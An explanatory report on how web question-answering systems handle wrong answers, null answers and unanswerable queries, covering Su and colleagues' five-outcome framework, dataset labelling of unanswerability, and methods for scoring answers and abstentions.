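# Wrong answers, null answers and risk to users in open-domain web question answering

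## What can a web question-answering system return?

Web question answering is the part of a search product that answers a query directly instead of returning only a list of pages. For example, when someone types "who invented the telegraph", the name Samuel Morse appears above the links. Researchers call the task open-domain because the queries can be about anything and the answers come from ordinary web pages rather than a prepared database.

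A direct answer is a specific answer shown to the user. A null answer is any output without a direct answer, such as a results page with no answer box, an "I don't know", or a statement that the question has no answer. Abstention means giving a null answer.

Direct answers save people from having to open and read web pages. Su, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Risk of Web Question Answering*, thought them especially valuable on phones, where the small screen makes browsing hard. They also worried about the effects of wrong answers, and they sorted everything a system can return into five outcomes.

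### From query to output

The system must first decide whether to attempt an answer. Many queries don't need one. For example, a person who types the name of a shop probably wants the shop's website. Su and colleagues assume a triggering component, a classifier that estimates whether a query is likely to have a short answer, and they study only the queries that pass it. Google applies a similar test to its featured snippets, the boxes at the top of the results that quote a passage from a web page. It shows one when its systems determine that specific passages on relevant pages can answer the question. AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's results, appear only when Google's systems judge that they add something to classic search. Google's *AI features and your website* says that they "often don't trigger". The decision to show an AI-written answer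 for a query is called activation.

In the retrieval step, the search engine ranks pages against the query and passes the best ones to the answering component. The 2019 system read one passage at a time, which Su and colleagues describe as typical in practice because reading more takes longer. Current systems search more widely. In what Google calls query fan-out, the model writes several related queries and runs them at once. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

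The system then extracts or generates an answer. In 2019 the usual tool was a machine reading comprehension model, which extracts the answer. It scores every word in the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the stretch of text with the best combined score, copied word for word from the page. Such models also have an extra "null" position, which stands for "no answer here". If the best-scoring start and end are both at that position, the model returns nothing.

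In a generating system, a language model reads the retrieved pages and writes a reply in its own words, usually with links to the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, and a grounded answer is one whose claims the cited sources support. The model can combine information from several pages, which extraction from one passage cannot do. It can also write something that appears on none of them, sometimes an invention and sometimes a true fact learned in training. The system can therefore sometimes answer a question correctly even when the retrieved pages don't contain the answer.

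Last, the system shows or withholds the answer. Su and colleagues add a model that gives each extracted answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system shows the answer only if the score reaches a set threshold. A null answer can therefore occur because the trigger never fires, the reading model picks the null position, or the score is below the threshold. The user sees the same page in all three cases.

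Google has published less about the order of its steps. The "Triggering" section of Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) covers checks that a system could run on the query alone, such as whether the topic is dangerous or a breaking story. It also covers "high confidence in the quality of the responses", which sounds like a check on a draft answer, though this isn't stated in the document.

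Google tightened some of these checks after a public embarrassment in May 2024, when an AI Overview answered the query "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its site. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and hardly any serious pages discussed it. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, describes better detection of nonsensical queries and new limits on when Overviews appear, so part of the remedy was to give more null answers.

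### What the user sees when no answer comes

On a results page with a 2019-style answer box, a null answer means that no box appears. Google shows featured snippets alongside its regular listings, but it may show no snippet when its systems detect that the results are prone to low-quality content. The links then move up and nothing marks the missing box, so a user who wasn't expecting one can't tell that the system withheld it.

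AI Overviews mostly behave the same way. They sit within the ordinary results, so a query without one returns just those results. Users cannot switch Overviews off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* points them to a "Web" filter that leaves only text links. An explicit notice may sometimes appear when there is no Overview, but the only evidence here is a single complaint on a Mozilla support forum, *error "Overview from AI is not available for this request"*, by daniil.kulikov.02, who saw the message only in Firefox.

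Results pages with an answer and those with a null answer have recently come to look more different. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that some desktop searches now open with a fully expanded Overview and a box labelled "Ask anything", with the website links further down.

A chatbot with a search tool has no results page to show when it can't answer, so it has to give a null answer in words, saying either that it found nothing reliable or that the question is based on a mistake. A reply can also be mixed. For example, the chatbot may decline to give the figure the user asked for but offer last year's instead. Anyone counting null answers has to decide how to classify mixed replies.

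AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, falls between the two designs. When it was an opt-in experiment in March 2025, Google said AI Mode would generally return web links if confidence in the AI-written response was not high, and that this was more likely for current events. Google presented the rule as caution for an early testing phase, which AI Mode has since moved well past, so the rule may not describe the product today. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported in November that the new model serves all AI Mode users and handles the hardest AI Overview questions.

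What a voice assistant can return depends largely on whether the device has a screen. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression*, played 14 recorded questions to four assistants on phones in February 2020. Apple's Siri spoke an answer to 5 and, for 8 of the other 9, searched the web and displayed a list of links. Microsoft's Cortana gave no spoken answer to 6, showing links for 2 of them and stating that it didn't know for the other 4. By the paper's count, Google Assistant showed links in 7 of 8 such cases, but the paper's other figures leave only 7 unanswered questions, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Amazon's Alexa gave some spoken reply to all 11 questions that it recognised. In *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions*, Siri likewise often replied "I found this on the web" and displayed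 a list. The researchers urged Apple to prefer spoken answers, since some patients have their hands full or have a disability.

A speaker without a display can't show a list of results. In May 2024, a bug left Siri on Apple's HomePod speakers unable to tell the time. Siri instead gave a null answer, saying it had found some web results and could show them if the user asked again from an iPhone (MacRumors, *Siri on HomePod Seems to Have Forgotten How to Give the Time*, 2024).

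Apple has since released a new assistant, Siri AI, but only for newer hardware (Christoffel, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*, September 2026). The original HomePod mini will never get it, according to Christoffel's *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini* (2026). It was still not enabled on the HomePod mini 2 in mid-November (MacRumors, *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2*, 2026). The older tests are therefore still relevant, at least for people who ask questions through a speaker.

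The system in *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) builds on the 2019 framework, but when a query is not answerable, it asks the user a clarifying question instead of doing nothing. This report also counts that as a null answer because it withholds a direct answer, though it leaves the user in a different position from getting no response.

### The five outcomes

Su and colleagues classify outcomes by whether the query is answerable and what the system returns. They call a query answerable if the answer exists in the top returned results. A query can be unanswerable for several reasons, from missing evidence to a false premise. The system can return a correct direct answer, an incorrect one, or a null answer. An unanswerable query has no correct direct answer, so there are five possible outcomes instead of six.

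| Outcome | Notation | Query | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | AD+ | answerable | right direct answer | "who invented the telegraph": Samuel Morse |
| Wrong answer | AD− | answerable | incorrect direct answer | "who made listerine": a name other than Joseph Lawrence |
| Missed answer | AN | answerable | null answer | "what time is it?": the HomePod offers web results |
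| Answer to an unanswerable query | UD | unanswerable | direct answer | "How many rocks should I eat?": an Overview built on satire |
| Correct null | UN | unanswerable | null answer | the same query about rocks: links only |

The first letter shows whether the question is answerable (A) or unanswerable (U), and the second shows whether the system returned a direct answer (D) or a null answer (N). When an answerable question gets a direct answer, a plus or minus shows whether that answer is right or wrong. Only the telegraph and Listerine examples come from Su and colleagues, who took them from search engines of the time.

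The Listerine example is the more instructive of the two. The search engine drew its answer from a passage that names Joseph Lawrence as the developer, so the query was answerable and retrieval had succeeded, but the system picked the wrong words from the passage. If neither that passage nor any other top result had named the developer, the same incorrect name would have been a UD. A user looking at the answer box could not tell these cases apart, but they need different fixes. A better reader would help with the Listerine query, while a UD calls for a system that recognises when the top results contain no answer.

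Real cases do not always fit into one row. For a while, a Google search for "How did the Romans tell time at night" produced a featured snippet about sundials, which do not work in the dark. Google later explained that the snippet was a response to "How did Romans tell time". Its systems' confidence was too low to show anything specific about the night, so they showed a near match. The page behind the snippet mentioned the right answer, water clocks. By the 2019 definitions this is an AD−, but an unusual one, because the text in the snippet was true and low confidence led to an answer to a different question. A threshold like the one in the 2019 framework would have led to a null.

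Su and colleagues claim that only AD− and UD carry risk for users, because these are the only cases in which the system shows an incorrect direct answer. They accept that AN is a model error but assign it no risk, because a null answer may not affect the user's search experience.

The 2019 paper has no table showing how often each of the five outcomes occurs. Its main dataset, SogouRC, starts from 30,000 queries in the logs of the Chinese search engine Sogou. About 40% of the items in the dataset are answerable and 60% are not, though each item is a query paired with a single passage, not a query as a user would experience it. For the outputs, the paper reports how well different confidence scores separate good answers from bad ones, but a reader can't calculate the five counts from those figures.

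### System A

Suppose a hypothetical System A receives 1,000 queries, of which 600 are answerable and 400 are not. On the answerable queries, it gives 480 correct answers and 60 wrong answers, and misses the other 60 by returning a null. On the unanswerable queries, it correctly returns a null for 280 and gives an answer for the other 120.

System A responds correctly to 76% of all queries, with 480 correct answers and 280 correct null answers. But users experience the system mainly through the answers it shows. Of those 660 answers, 180 (27%) are bad. Sixty of these are wrong answers, and the other 120, or two thirds, are answers to unanswerable queries.

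A test that used only answerable queries would miss most of this. On the 600 answerable queries, System A returns 540 answers, of which 60 are wrong, an error rate of 11%. Across all queries, it returns 340 null answers, of which 60, or 18%, are for queries that were answerable.

The mix of queries also matters a good deal. Suppose only the share of unanswerable queries changes, while System A's rates stay fixed. It answers 80% of answerable queries correctly, answers 10% incorrectly and returns no answer to the other 10%. It also answers 30% of unanswerable queries.

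| Answerable / unanswerable | Right behaviour | Answers shown | Bad answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 79% | 840 | 120 (14%) |
| 600 / 400 | 76% | 660 | 180 (27%) |
| 400 / 600 | 74% | 540 | 220 (41%) |

The share of queries on which the system behaves correctly falls only slightly, from 79% to 74%, but the share of the answers it shows that are bad nearly triples. In the bottom row, which has the same proportions as SogouRC, more than four in five of the bad answers are UD.

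## What makes a query unanswerable, and who decides?

In the System A example, 400 queries were unanswerable by assumption. In a real test, someone has to decide which queries have no answer, and the decision depends on where that person looks. A query can lack an answer in one passage, in the search results or on the whole web. It may also be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, because it rests on a false assumption, or because it leaves out a detail that the answer depends on.

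### Six kinds of unanswerable query

| Why there is no answer | Example | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the passage | "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", with a paragraph that mentions the treaty but not its name | Read other passages before giving a null |
| Not in the retrieved results | "who sang the song angel of my life", with only a page about a different song | Search again, then say that the search found nothing |
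| Not on the web | The name of the father of Abdus Sattar Khan, a Bangladeshi space researcher | Say that no source could be found |
| Unknown to anyone | "What is the meaning of life?" | Say that there is no agreed answer |
| False premise | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" | Correct the premise |
| Underspecified | "cost to mail letter to usa" | Ask which country the letter is coming from |

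The treaty question comes from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). The examples about the song, the scientist and the film come from *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020), and the other two come from *Query Answerability Classifier for Direct Answer Module in Web Search Engines* (Wang, 2021).

A results page that can only show or omit an answer box gives the same null answer in all six cases, but a system that replies in words can do better. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) describes ideal replies mainly for questions about photographs, but most of the advice also applies to search. If nobody could answer, the system should say that it isn't possible to tell. If someone else might know, it should say only that it can't judge. If the premise is false, it should deny the premise and, where possible, clear up the confusion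 behind it. For the Harry Potter query, that means explaining that the sixth film's release was moved from 2008 to 2009.

According to *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, a system should respond to an underspecified query by pointing out the missing details, presenting several interpretations or listing options from the passages it has found. It should not guess at the query's meaning or reply "I don't know".

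Current systems seldom ask the user to clarify an underspecified query. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from benchmark questions and gave the shortened versions to three deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The agents mostly did not indicate that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. The reports met the original need less well, but for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited pages supported the claims about as often as they did with the full questions. An answer to an underspecified query can therefore be supported by its sources and still address a different question from the one the user had in mind.

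The six kinds overlap. The definitions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) separate underspecified queries from those with no known answer by whether more detail would help. The price of posting a letter to the United States is easy to find once the user says which country they are posting from, but no extra detail settles the meaning of life. Some kinds also depend on the system. *AbstentionBench* has a "stale" category for questions about events after a model's training. A model working from memory can't be relied on to answer these, but they are routine for a search engine. Better search doesn't always help. Davis recalls an example, attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, about whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. Somebody knows, but the answer is unlikely to be on any web page.

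### How datasets produce the label

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Evidence behind the label | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google search queries | one Wikipedia page, 131 paragraphs on average | 50.1% |
| TyDi QA | native speakers of 11 languages | one Wikipedia page, 41 paragraphs on average | 59.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | crowdworkers who had read the paragraph | one paragraph | 33.4% |
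| SogouRC | Sogou search queries | one passage from the search results | about 60% |

The first three percentages are for the training data. For Natural Questions and TyDi QA, an annotator receives a question and one Wikipedia page, then looks for a paragraph that answers the question. The annotator marks the question unanswerable if the page has no answer or if the necessary information is spread over several paragraphs. Someone who read the whole page could therefore answer some of these "unanswerable" questions.

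The share of unanswerable questions varies across SQuAD 2.0 and rises to 48.9% in the test data, because Rajpurkar and colleagues removed test articles for which they had no unanswerable questions. A system that returned a null answer to every test question would score 48.9 out of 100.

The SogouRC figure is the easiest to misread, because it counts query-passage pairs. Su and colleagues had 299,429 of them, or about ten per query. If four of a query's ten passages contain the answer, the dataset has four answerable items and six unanswerable ones, although anyone with all ten passages could answer the query. Sogou had also selected queries that a short answer could satisfy. The 60% is therefore compatible with every query being answerable, and it can't be used to estimate how many searches have no answer. The bottom row of System A's table, which uses this proportion, is best read as a stress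 test.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also apply the label to a pair, in their case a query and all the text the system retrieved for it. They call the context sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer to the query. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

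The definition deliberately allows a "plausible" answer to be wrong, so that a system can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. The satirical article about eating rocks, for example, supplied an answer of the right type, so the context was arguably sufficient. The Overview's mistake would then be classified as a wrong answer (AD−) instead of an answer to an unanswerable query (UD), though the user would see the same bad advice either way.

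Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the labelling. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items. They then applied it to 500 questions from Musique, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Musique's creators class all 500 as answerable, but the model labelled 55.4% as lacking sufficient context.

The label "unknown to anyone" depends on consensus. Zhangyue Yin and colleagues collected 2,858 apparently unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Three analysts judged each question independently, and the researchers kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable, dropping nearly two thirds because at least one analyst did not.

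### Why the annotators found no answer

Asai and Choi investigated why annotators of Natural Questions and TyDi QA had unanimously marked some questions unanswerable. They took 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu from TyDi QA. They and five native speakers searched the web for answers and sorted the questions into six categories.

| Reason | Example from Natural Questions | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
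|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, but the answer is not in the page's paragraphs | "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" | 112 | 212 |
| Needs a longer explanation than any one paragraph gives | the difference between a Bernese and a Swiss mountain dog | 87 | 23 |
| Needs facts from several paragraphs or pages | "how many states in india have at least one international border" | 29 | 53 |
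| Ill-formed, ambiguous or subjective query | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 165 | 29 |
| False premise | the Harry Potter query | 14 | 7 |
| The annotator missed an answer on the page | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" | 35 | 25 |
| Total | | 442 | 349 |

The totals fall slightly short of the 450 and 350 questions sampled, and the paper doesn't account for the other nine.

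The top three rows are valid questions that the annotators couldn't answer from a single paragraph of the page they had. They make up 228 of the 442 Natural Questions items (52%) and 288 of the 349 TyDi QA items (83%). Many of them have answers elsewhere. For the factual questions in Natural Questions, about three quarters of the answers that Asai and Choi located were on websites outside Wikipedia. In TyDi QA, over half were on a different Wikipedia page, and others were in tables that the dataset's creators had removed. Many of the questions labelled "unanswerable" are therefore answerable for a system that can search the open web. Only a small number, mostly in Bengali and Telugu, had no answer anywhere that the annotators looked.

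False premises are rare in both datasets, at 3% and 2%. Ill-formed queries are the largest group in Natural Questions but a small one in TyDi QA, probably because people type fragments into Google but write proper questions when a researcher asks for them. Someone who typed the name of the Judds' album may just have wanted a page about it. A search engine's trigger should filter out many such queries before they reach the answering system.

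How unanswerable questions are categorized depends on the annotator. Asai and Choi agreed on only about 70% of the questions at first, and on over 90% after discussing the categories. In the earlier *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 20 were not questions at all and 4 were vague. That total of 24% is well below the 37% that Asai and Choi put in their ill-formed category.

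### Questions written to deceive

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions that a system couldn't spot from the vocabulary alone. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that were relevant to a paragraph but not answered by it, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of a plausible type. The paragraph behind the treaty question mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system that looks for the name of a law near the words "1937 treaty" will pick the Act.

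To test whether this made a difference, they built an easier version, in which software paired ordinary questions with other paragraphs from the same article. These pairs are closer to what poor retrieval produces. The best model scored 83.0 out of 100 on the easier version and 67.6 on the deceptive questions. About half of the wrong answers to the deceptive questions, from people as well as models, matched the planted decoys exactly.

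Su and colleagues found a similar gap between SQuAD 2.0 and SogouRC, which surprised them because they had expected real search queries to be harder. They calculated the risk that would remain if a perfect confidence score decided which answers to show, averaged over all possible thresholds. With BERT as the reading model, this risk was 7.92 for SQuAD 2.0 and 5.23 for SogouRC, where lower is better. Their explanation is that real queries are often unanswerable because the search engine found no related passage, and a model can recognise an unrelated passage fairly easily. This comparison is looser than the one by Rajpurkar and colleagues because the two datasets also differ in language and in their answerable questions.

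Later models reversed the earlier order, doing better on SQuAD 2.0 than on Natural Questions or TyDi QA. Asai and Choi reported that a leading model, given the SQuAD 2.0 paragraph, correctly judged whether a question was answerable 94.1% of the time. The models they used for Natural Questions and TyDi QA were right 82.5% and 79.4% of the time. A SQuAD 2.0 question has one short paragraph to check, while a Natural Questions page has over a hundred, and a real query may be partly answered somewhere among them. Inconsistent labels may also limit the score. Pairs of human annotators agreed on whether a Natural Questions item was answerable only 78.9% of the time, so a model at 82.5% may have little room to improve.

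A model that saw only the question got 72.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0. Some real queries are visibly unanswerable in this format, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world", which no single paragraph is likely to cover. The deceptive questions in SQuAD 2.0 look like any others until someone reads the paragraph. Learning to handle them doesn't seem to prepare a model for search either. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites evidence that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 perform poorly on questions from other sources.

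### Wrong and outdated labels

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their own "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 were answerable. In Asai and Choi's sample from Natural Questions, annotators had missed an answer on the page in 35 of 442 cases (8%). The annotators had been unanimous on all the sampled questions, so the error rate may be higher for contested ones. If a system finds an answer that the annotators missed, its correct answer (AD+) is scored as a UD. This happened with Asai and Choi's own model.

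Datasets can also make the opposite error and label an unanswerable question as answerable. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes/no questions that already had answers in two datasets. They marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% from BoolQ-X as unanswerable. One was "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", paired with a passage about Nintendo 64 games that never mentions Australia. A system that sensibly returns a null answer here would be marked as missing an answer (AN).

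A label of "unanswerable" can also describe the evidence correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a system will answer correctly. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the retrieved context was insufficient. If a researcher defines answerability by the retrieved text, as Su and colleagues do, all these correct answers fall under UD. Su and colleagues' claim that every UD carries risk made sense for a system that could only copy words from a passage, but it doesn't automatically hold for one that can also use what it learned in training.

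Suppose 60 of System A's 120 answers to unanswerable queries were correct, because the system found them on pages the annotators never saw. The number of bad answers would fall from 180 to 120, and their share of all answers shown from 27% to 18%, with no change to the system.

Labels can also go out of date. In a dataset from 2023, the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" is China, so a system that says India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the questions in Natural Questions whose answers can change (10.19% of 7,830), then searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, 24.19% of the labels on these questions were out of date, or about 2.5% of the whole dataset. Their search pipeline was right in only about 90% of the cases they checked by hand, so some of this apparent change is probably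 pipeline error.

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions. Depending on the model, between 9.5% and 24.1% of these questions received a current answer that was marked wrong, so an AD+ was scored as an AD−. An unanswerable label can also become outdated. A question about next year's election winner has no answer today, but if nobody updates the label after the vote, a system that answers correctly will be scored as producing a UD.

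Underspecified questions are also a problem, because the dataset's creators may have accepted one reading and the system another. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in Natural Questions. The recorded answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer of Leicester City counts as wrong, though the question doesn't specify the championship, the year or the measure of wealth. Another of the paper's examples asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The dataset accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong for answering Wagner. The best response would have corrected the premise.

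When Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite the underspecified questions in Natural Questions to supply the missing details, GPT-4o's score on them rose from 37.0 to 57.3. The rewriting model had seen the recorded answers, so this gain is an upper limit on what clearer questions could achieve. Even so, a fair number of apparent wrong answers seem to result from underspecified questions.

### How many real queries are unanswerable?

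There is little direct evidence from search logs. Wang labelled 500 queries that Microsoft had sampled from its Bing search logs, and judged 100 of them (20%) unanswerable. The criteria concerned only the query, which had to be comprehensible and detailed enough, have an answer that would hold for people in general, and not ask for images or other media. A clear query with no answer on the web would have counted as answerable. The study is a student's unpublished draft, and its single labeller got through all 500 queries in about four and a half hours. Some of the decisions are debatable. Wang counted "how many representatives does oklahoma have" as unanswerable because it doesn't say which kind of representative, but many people would be content with the number in Congress.

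Natural Questions also consists of real queries and marks 14% of them as bad questions, roughly in line with Wang's 20%. The dataset's headline figure of 50.1% reflects the limits of a single Wikipedia page more than flaws in the queries. Outside web search, Davis notes that 28% of the questions in VizWiz, which blind and visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, were unanswerable. Many of the photographs were poor, so that figure doesn't transfer to text queries.

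Estimates of underspecification vary even more. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify questions in four datasets and found that the share that were underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, a set of complex research questions. These figures are rough because the classifier was right only 71–77% of the time on questions with known labels, and neither dataset is a sample of searches. Wen and colleagues looked at logs from three junior researchers using a deep research agent. In 176 of 203 conversations where the researcher had reworded the original query, the final version contained new information. The information missing at first was most often the scope, such as a time period or place. Because the sample included only conversations with a reworded query, it doesn't show how often people leave information out.

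System A's results depend on which estimate is right. It answers 90% of answerable queries, including 10% incorrectly, and 30% of unanswerable ones. If *u* is the share of queries that are unanswerable, the share of bad answers among those it shows is

(0.1(1 − *u*) + 0.3*u*) / (0.9(1 − *u*) + 0.3*u*).

This comes to 18% with Wang's 20%, and to 33% with the 50.1% from Natural Questions. The same system could look nearly twice as risky on one dataset as on another, even if every label were correct.

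## How are answers and null answers scored?

Besides correct labels for the queries, a test needs a way to grade each output and a rule for turning the grades into a score. The choice of grading method or scoring rule can change which of two systems looks better.

### Matching strings

The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare it with a recorded one. The usual script for SQuAD 2.0 puts both in lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and checks whether the results are identical, a test called exact match. For the Listerine query, "joseph lawrence" passes and "Dr. Joseph Lawrence" fails. The script also gives partial credit through an F1 score, which it calculates from the words that the two strings share. Two of the three words in "Dr. Joseph Lawrence" are in the recorded answer (a precision of 2/3), and both words of the recorded answer are in the output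 (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.8. A null answer is an empty string, which scores 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one.

String matching suits a system that copies words from a page or returns nothing, but it works badly on a chatbot that writes sentences. A looser test that accepts any output containing the recorded answer would mark "I couldn't confirm that Joseph Lawrence made Listerine" as correct. Null answers in words have no fixed form, so a script that looks for "I don't know" will miss "I found no reliable source". Zhangyue Yin and colleagues tried to solve this problem with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. They treated a reply as an abstention if its embedding was close enough to those of typical expressions of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* judged that this method couldn't handle the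 many ways a model can decline to answer.

### Judge models

Most current tests use a judge model, a language model that receives the question, the recorded answer and the output, and returns a grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set of grades with SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The judge grades each output as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question has a single indisputable answer, which makes grading easier and means that only three of the five outcomes (AD+, AD− and AN) can occur. At least one audit of deployed search products has since used the same questions.

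Most scoring difficulties involve replies that are true but incomplete. Suppose the question asks when several countries signed the 1937 whaling agreement, the recorded answer is 8 June 1937, and the system replies "June 1937". The grade for this reply differs across three sets of definitions. One is in a judge prompt headed "SimpleQA" in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters. Another is in *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a Chinese-language counterpart to the original SimpleQA benchmark. The last is in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a knowledge benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which adds a fourth grade for partially correct answers.

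| Grading method | Likely grade for "June 1937" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | the strings differ |
| *Cortex* | incorrect | incomplete answers are incorrect |
| *Chinese SimpleQA* | not attempted | the recorded answer is not fully given, but nothing contradicts it |
| Jackson and colleagues | partially correct | accurate and nearly complete, but without enough detail |

If a wrong answer loses a point, this reply loses one under the *Cortex* definitions but not under those of *Chinese SimpleQA*, although both use the same three grades. "SimpleQA" results from two papers may therefore measure slightly different things.

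A longer reply can be marked incorrect for more reasons. Under the *Cortex* definitions, a reply that names Joseph Lawrence but adds a false date for the invention is incorrect, because it contains a false claim. In *Chinese SimpleQA*, an answer that contradicts the recorded one is incorrect even if the reply later resolves the contradiction, as when a chatbot gives the wrong name and then corrects itself.

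### What counts as abstention?

The judge in *AbstentionBench* instead classifies each reply as an abstention or not. A separate judge grades the remaining replies for correctness if there is a recorded answer. The benchmark defines abstention broadly, to include "I don't know", expressions of uncertainty, caveats, objections to the question and partial answers.

The judge's prompt gives separate guidance for different kinds of question. A reply to a question with a false premise is an abstention if it points out the mistake, even if it then answers a corrected version. A reply that corrects the date in the Harry Potter query would count. A reply to an ambiguous question can list an answer for each reading and still be an abstention, as long as it acknowledges the ambiguity. A reply to "cost to mail letter to usa" that gives the prices from Canada, Britain and Mexico could therefore be an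 abstention, although the user may well get the price they wanted. If the answer changes over time, an approximate figure with a disclaimer about the model's training date is enough.

Many of these replies would be direct answers in this report's terms, so the benchmark's abstention rates aren't rates of null answers. The judge is also supposed to ignore whether a reply is accurate. A reply that gives a made-up figure with a suitable caveat therefore counts as an abstention, and as a success if the question is unanswerable. A user who skips the caveat and uses the figure has received a UD.

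### Do judges agree with people?

Three of the *AbstentionBench* researchers labelled 300 replies by hand, discussing any they disagreed on. They used half the replies to develop the judge and the other half to test it.

| Judge model | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

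Precision here is the fraction of the judge's "yes" verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the fraction of human-labelled abstentions that the judge found. The researchers chose the smallest model because it was cheap, had the best recall and agreed with people about as often as the others did.

A judge with an 88% agreement rate can still make good and bad models look more alike than they are. The figures in the table imply that the chosen judge detects 83% of real abstentions and mislabels about 9% of other replies as abstentions. If those rates hold across the benchmark, a model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on about 76%, and one that never abstains will appear to do so on 9%. With only 150 test replies, the 88% could easily be off by five points in either direction.

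The prompt also shows the judge whether abstention was the right response to the question, with a warning that this label may be unreliable. The label could help the judge with difficult cases, but it could also lead the judge to read a vague reply as an abstention because abstention was the right response.

Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with manual grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with it most closely. A judge can give credit to a confident bluff, a problem that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for benchmarks graded by language models. This mistake turns an AD− into an AD+ and makes guessing look better than it is.

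### Accuracy, together and apart

TREC, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had a question-answering track from 1999 to 2007. From 2001, some of its questions had no known answer in the collection of news articles, and a system could return "NIL". A correct NIL earned the same credit as any other correct answer, and an incorrect NIL earned nothing, like any other wrong answer. The score therefore treated AN and AD− as equally bad. In 2002 the organisers also had systems rank their answers by confidence, and mistakes near the top of the list lowered the score the most.

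Plain accuracy works in much the same way, as a comparison of System A with System B shows. System B receives the same 1,000 queries but withholds more answers.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (AD+) | 480 | 360 |
| Wrong answer (AD−) | 60 | 20 |
| Missed answer (AN) | 60 | 220 |
| Answer to an unanswerable query (UD) | 120 | 30 |
| Correct null (UN) | 280 | 370 |

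System A behaves correctly on 76% of queries and System B on 73%, so A has the higher overall accuracy. But 180 of the answers that A shows are bad (27%), compared with 50 of B's (12%).

Accuracy is more informative when reported separately for answerable and unanswerable queries. On answerable queries, A is right 80% of the time and B 60%. On unanswerable queries, A correctly gives a null answer 70% of the time and B 92.5%. The average of the two accuracies, which gives both kinds of query equal weight, is slightly higher for B (76%) than for A (75%).

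*AbstentionBench* mainly reports abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a system abstains. A system that never answered anything would score 100%, so the researchers also calculate precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. They concentrate on recall because the models they tested seldom abstained when they shouldn't have. A's precision is 82% and B's is 63%, meaning that more than a third of B's null answers are for queries it could have answered.

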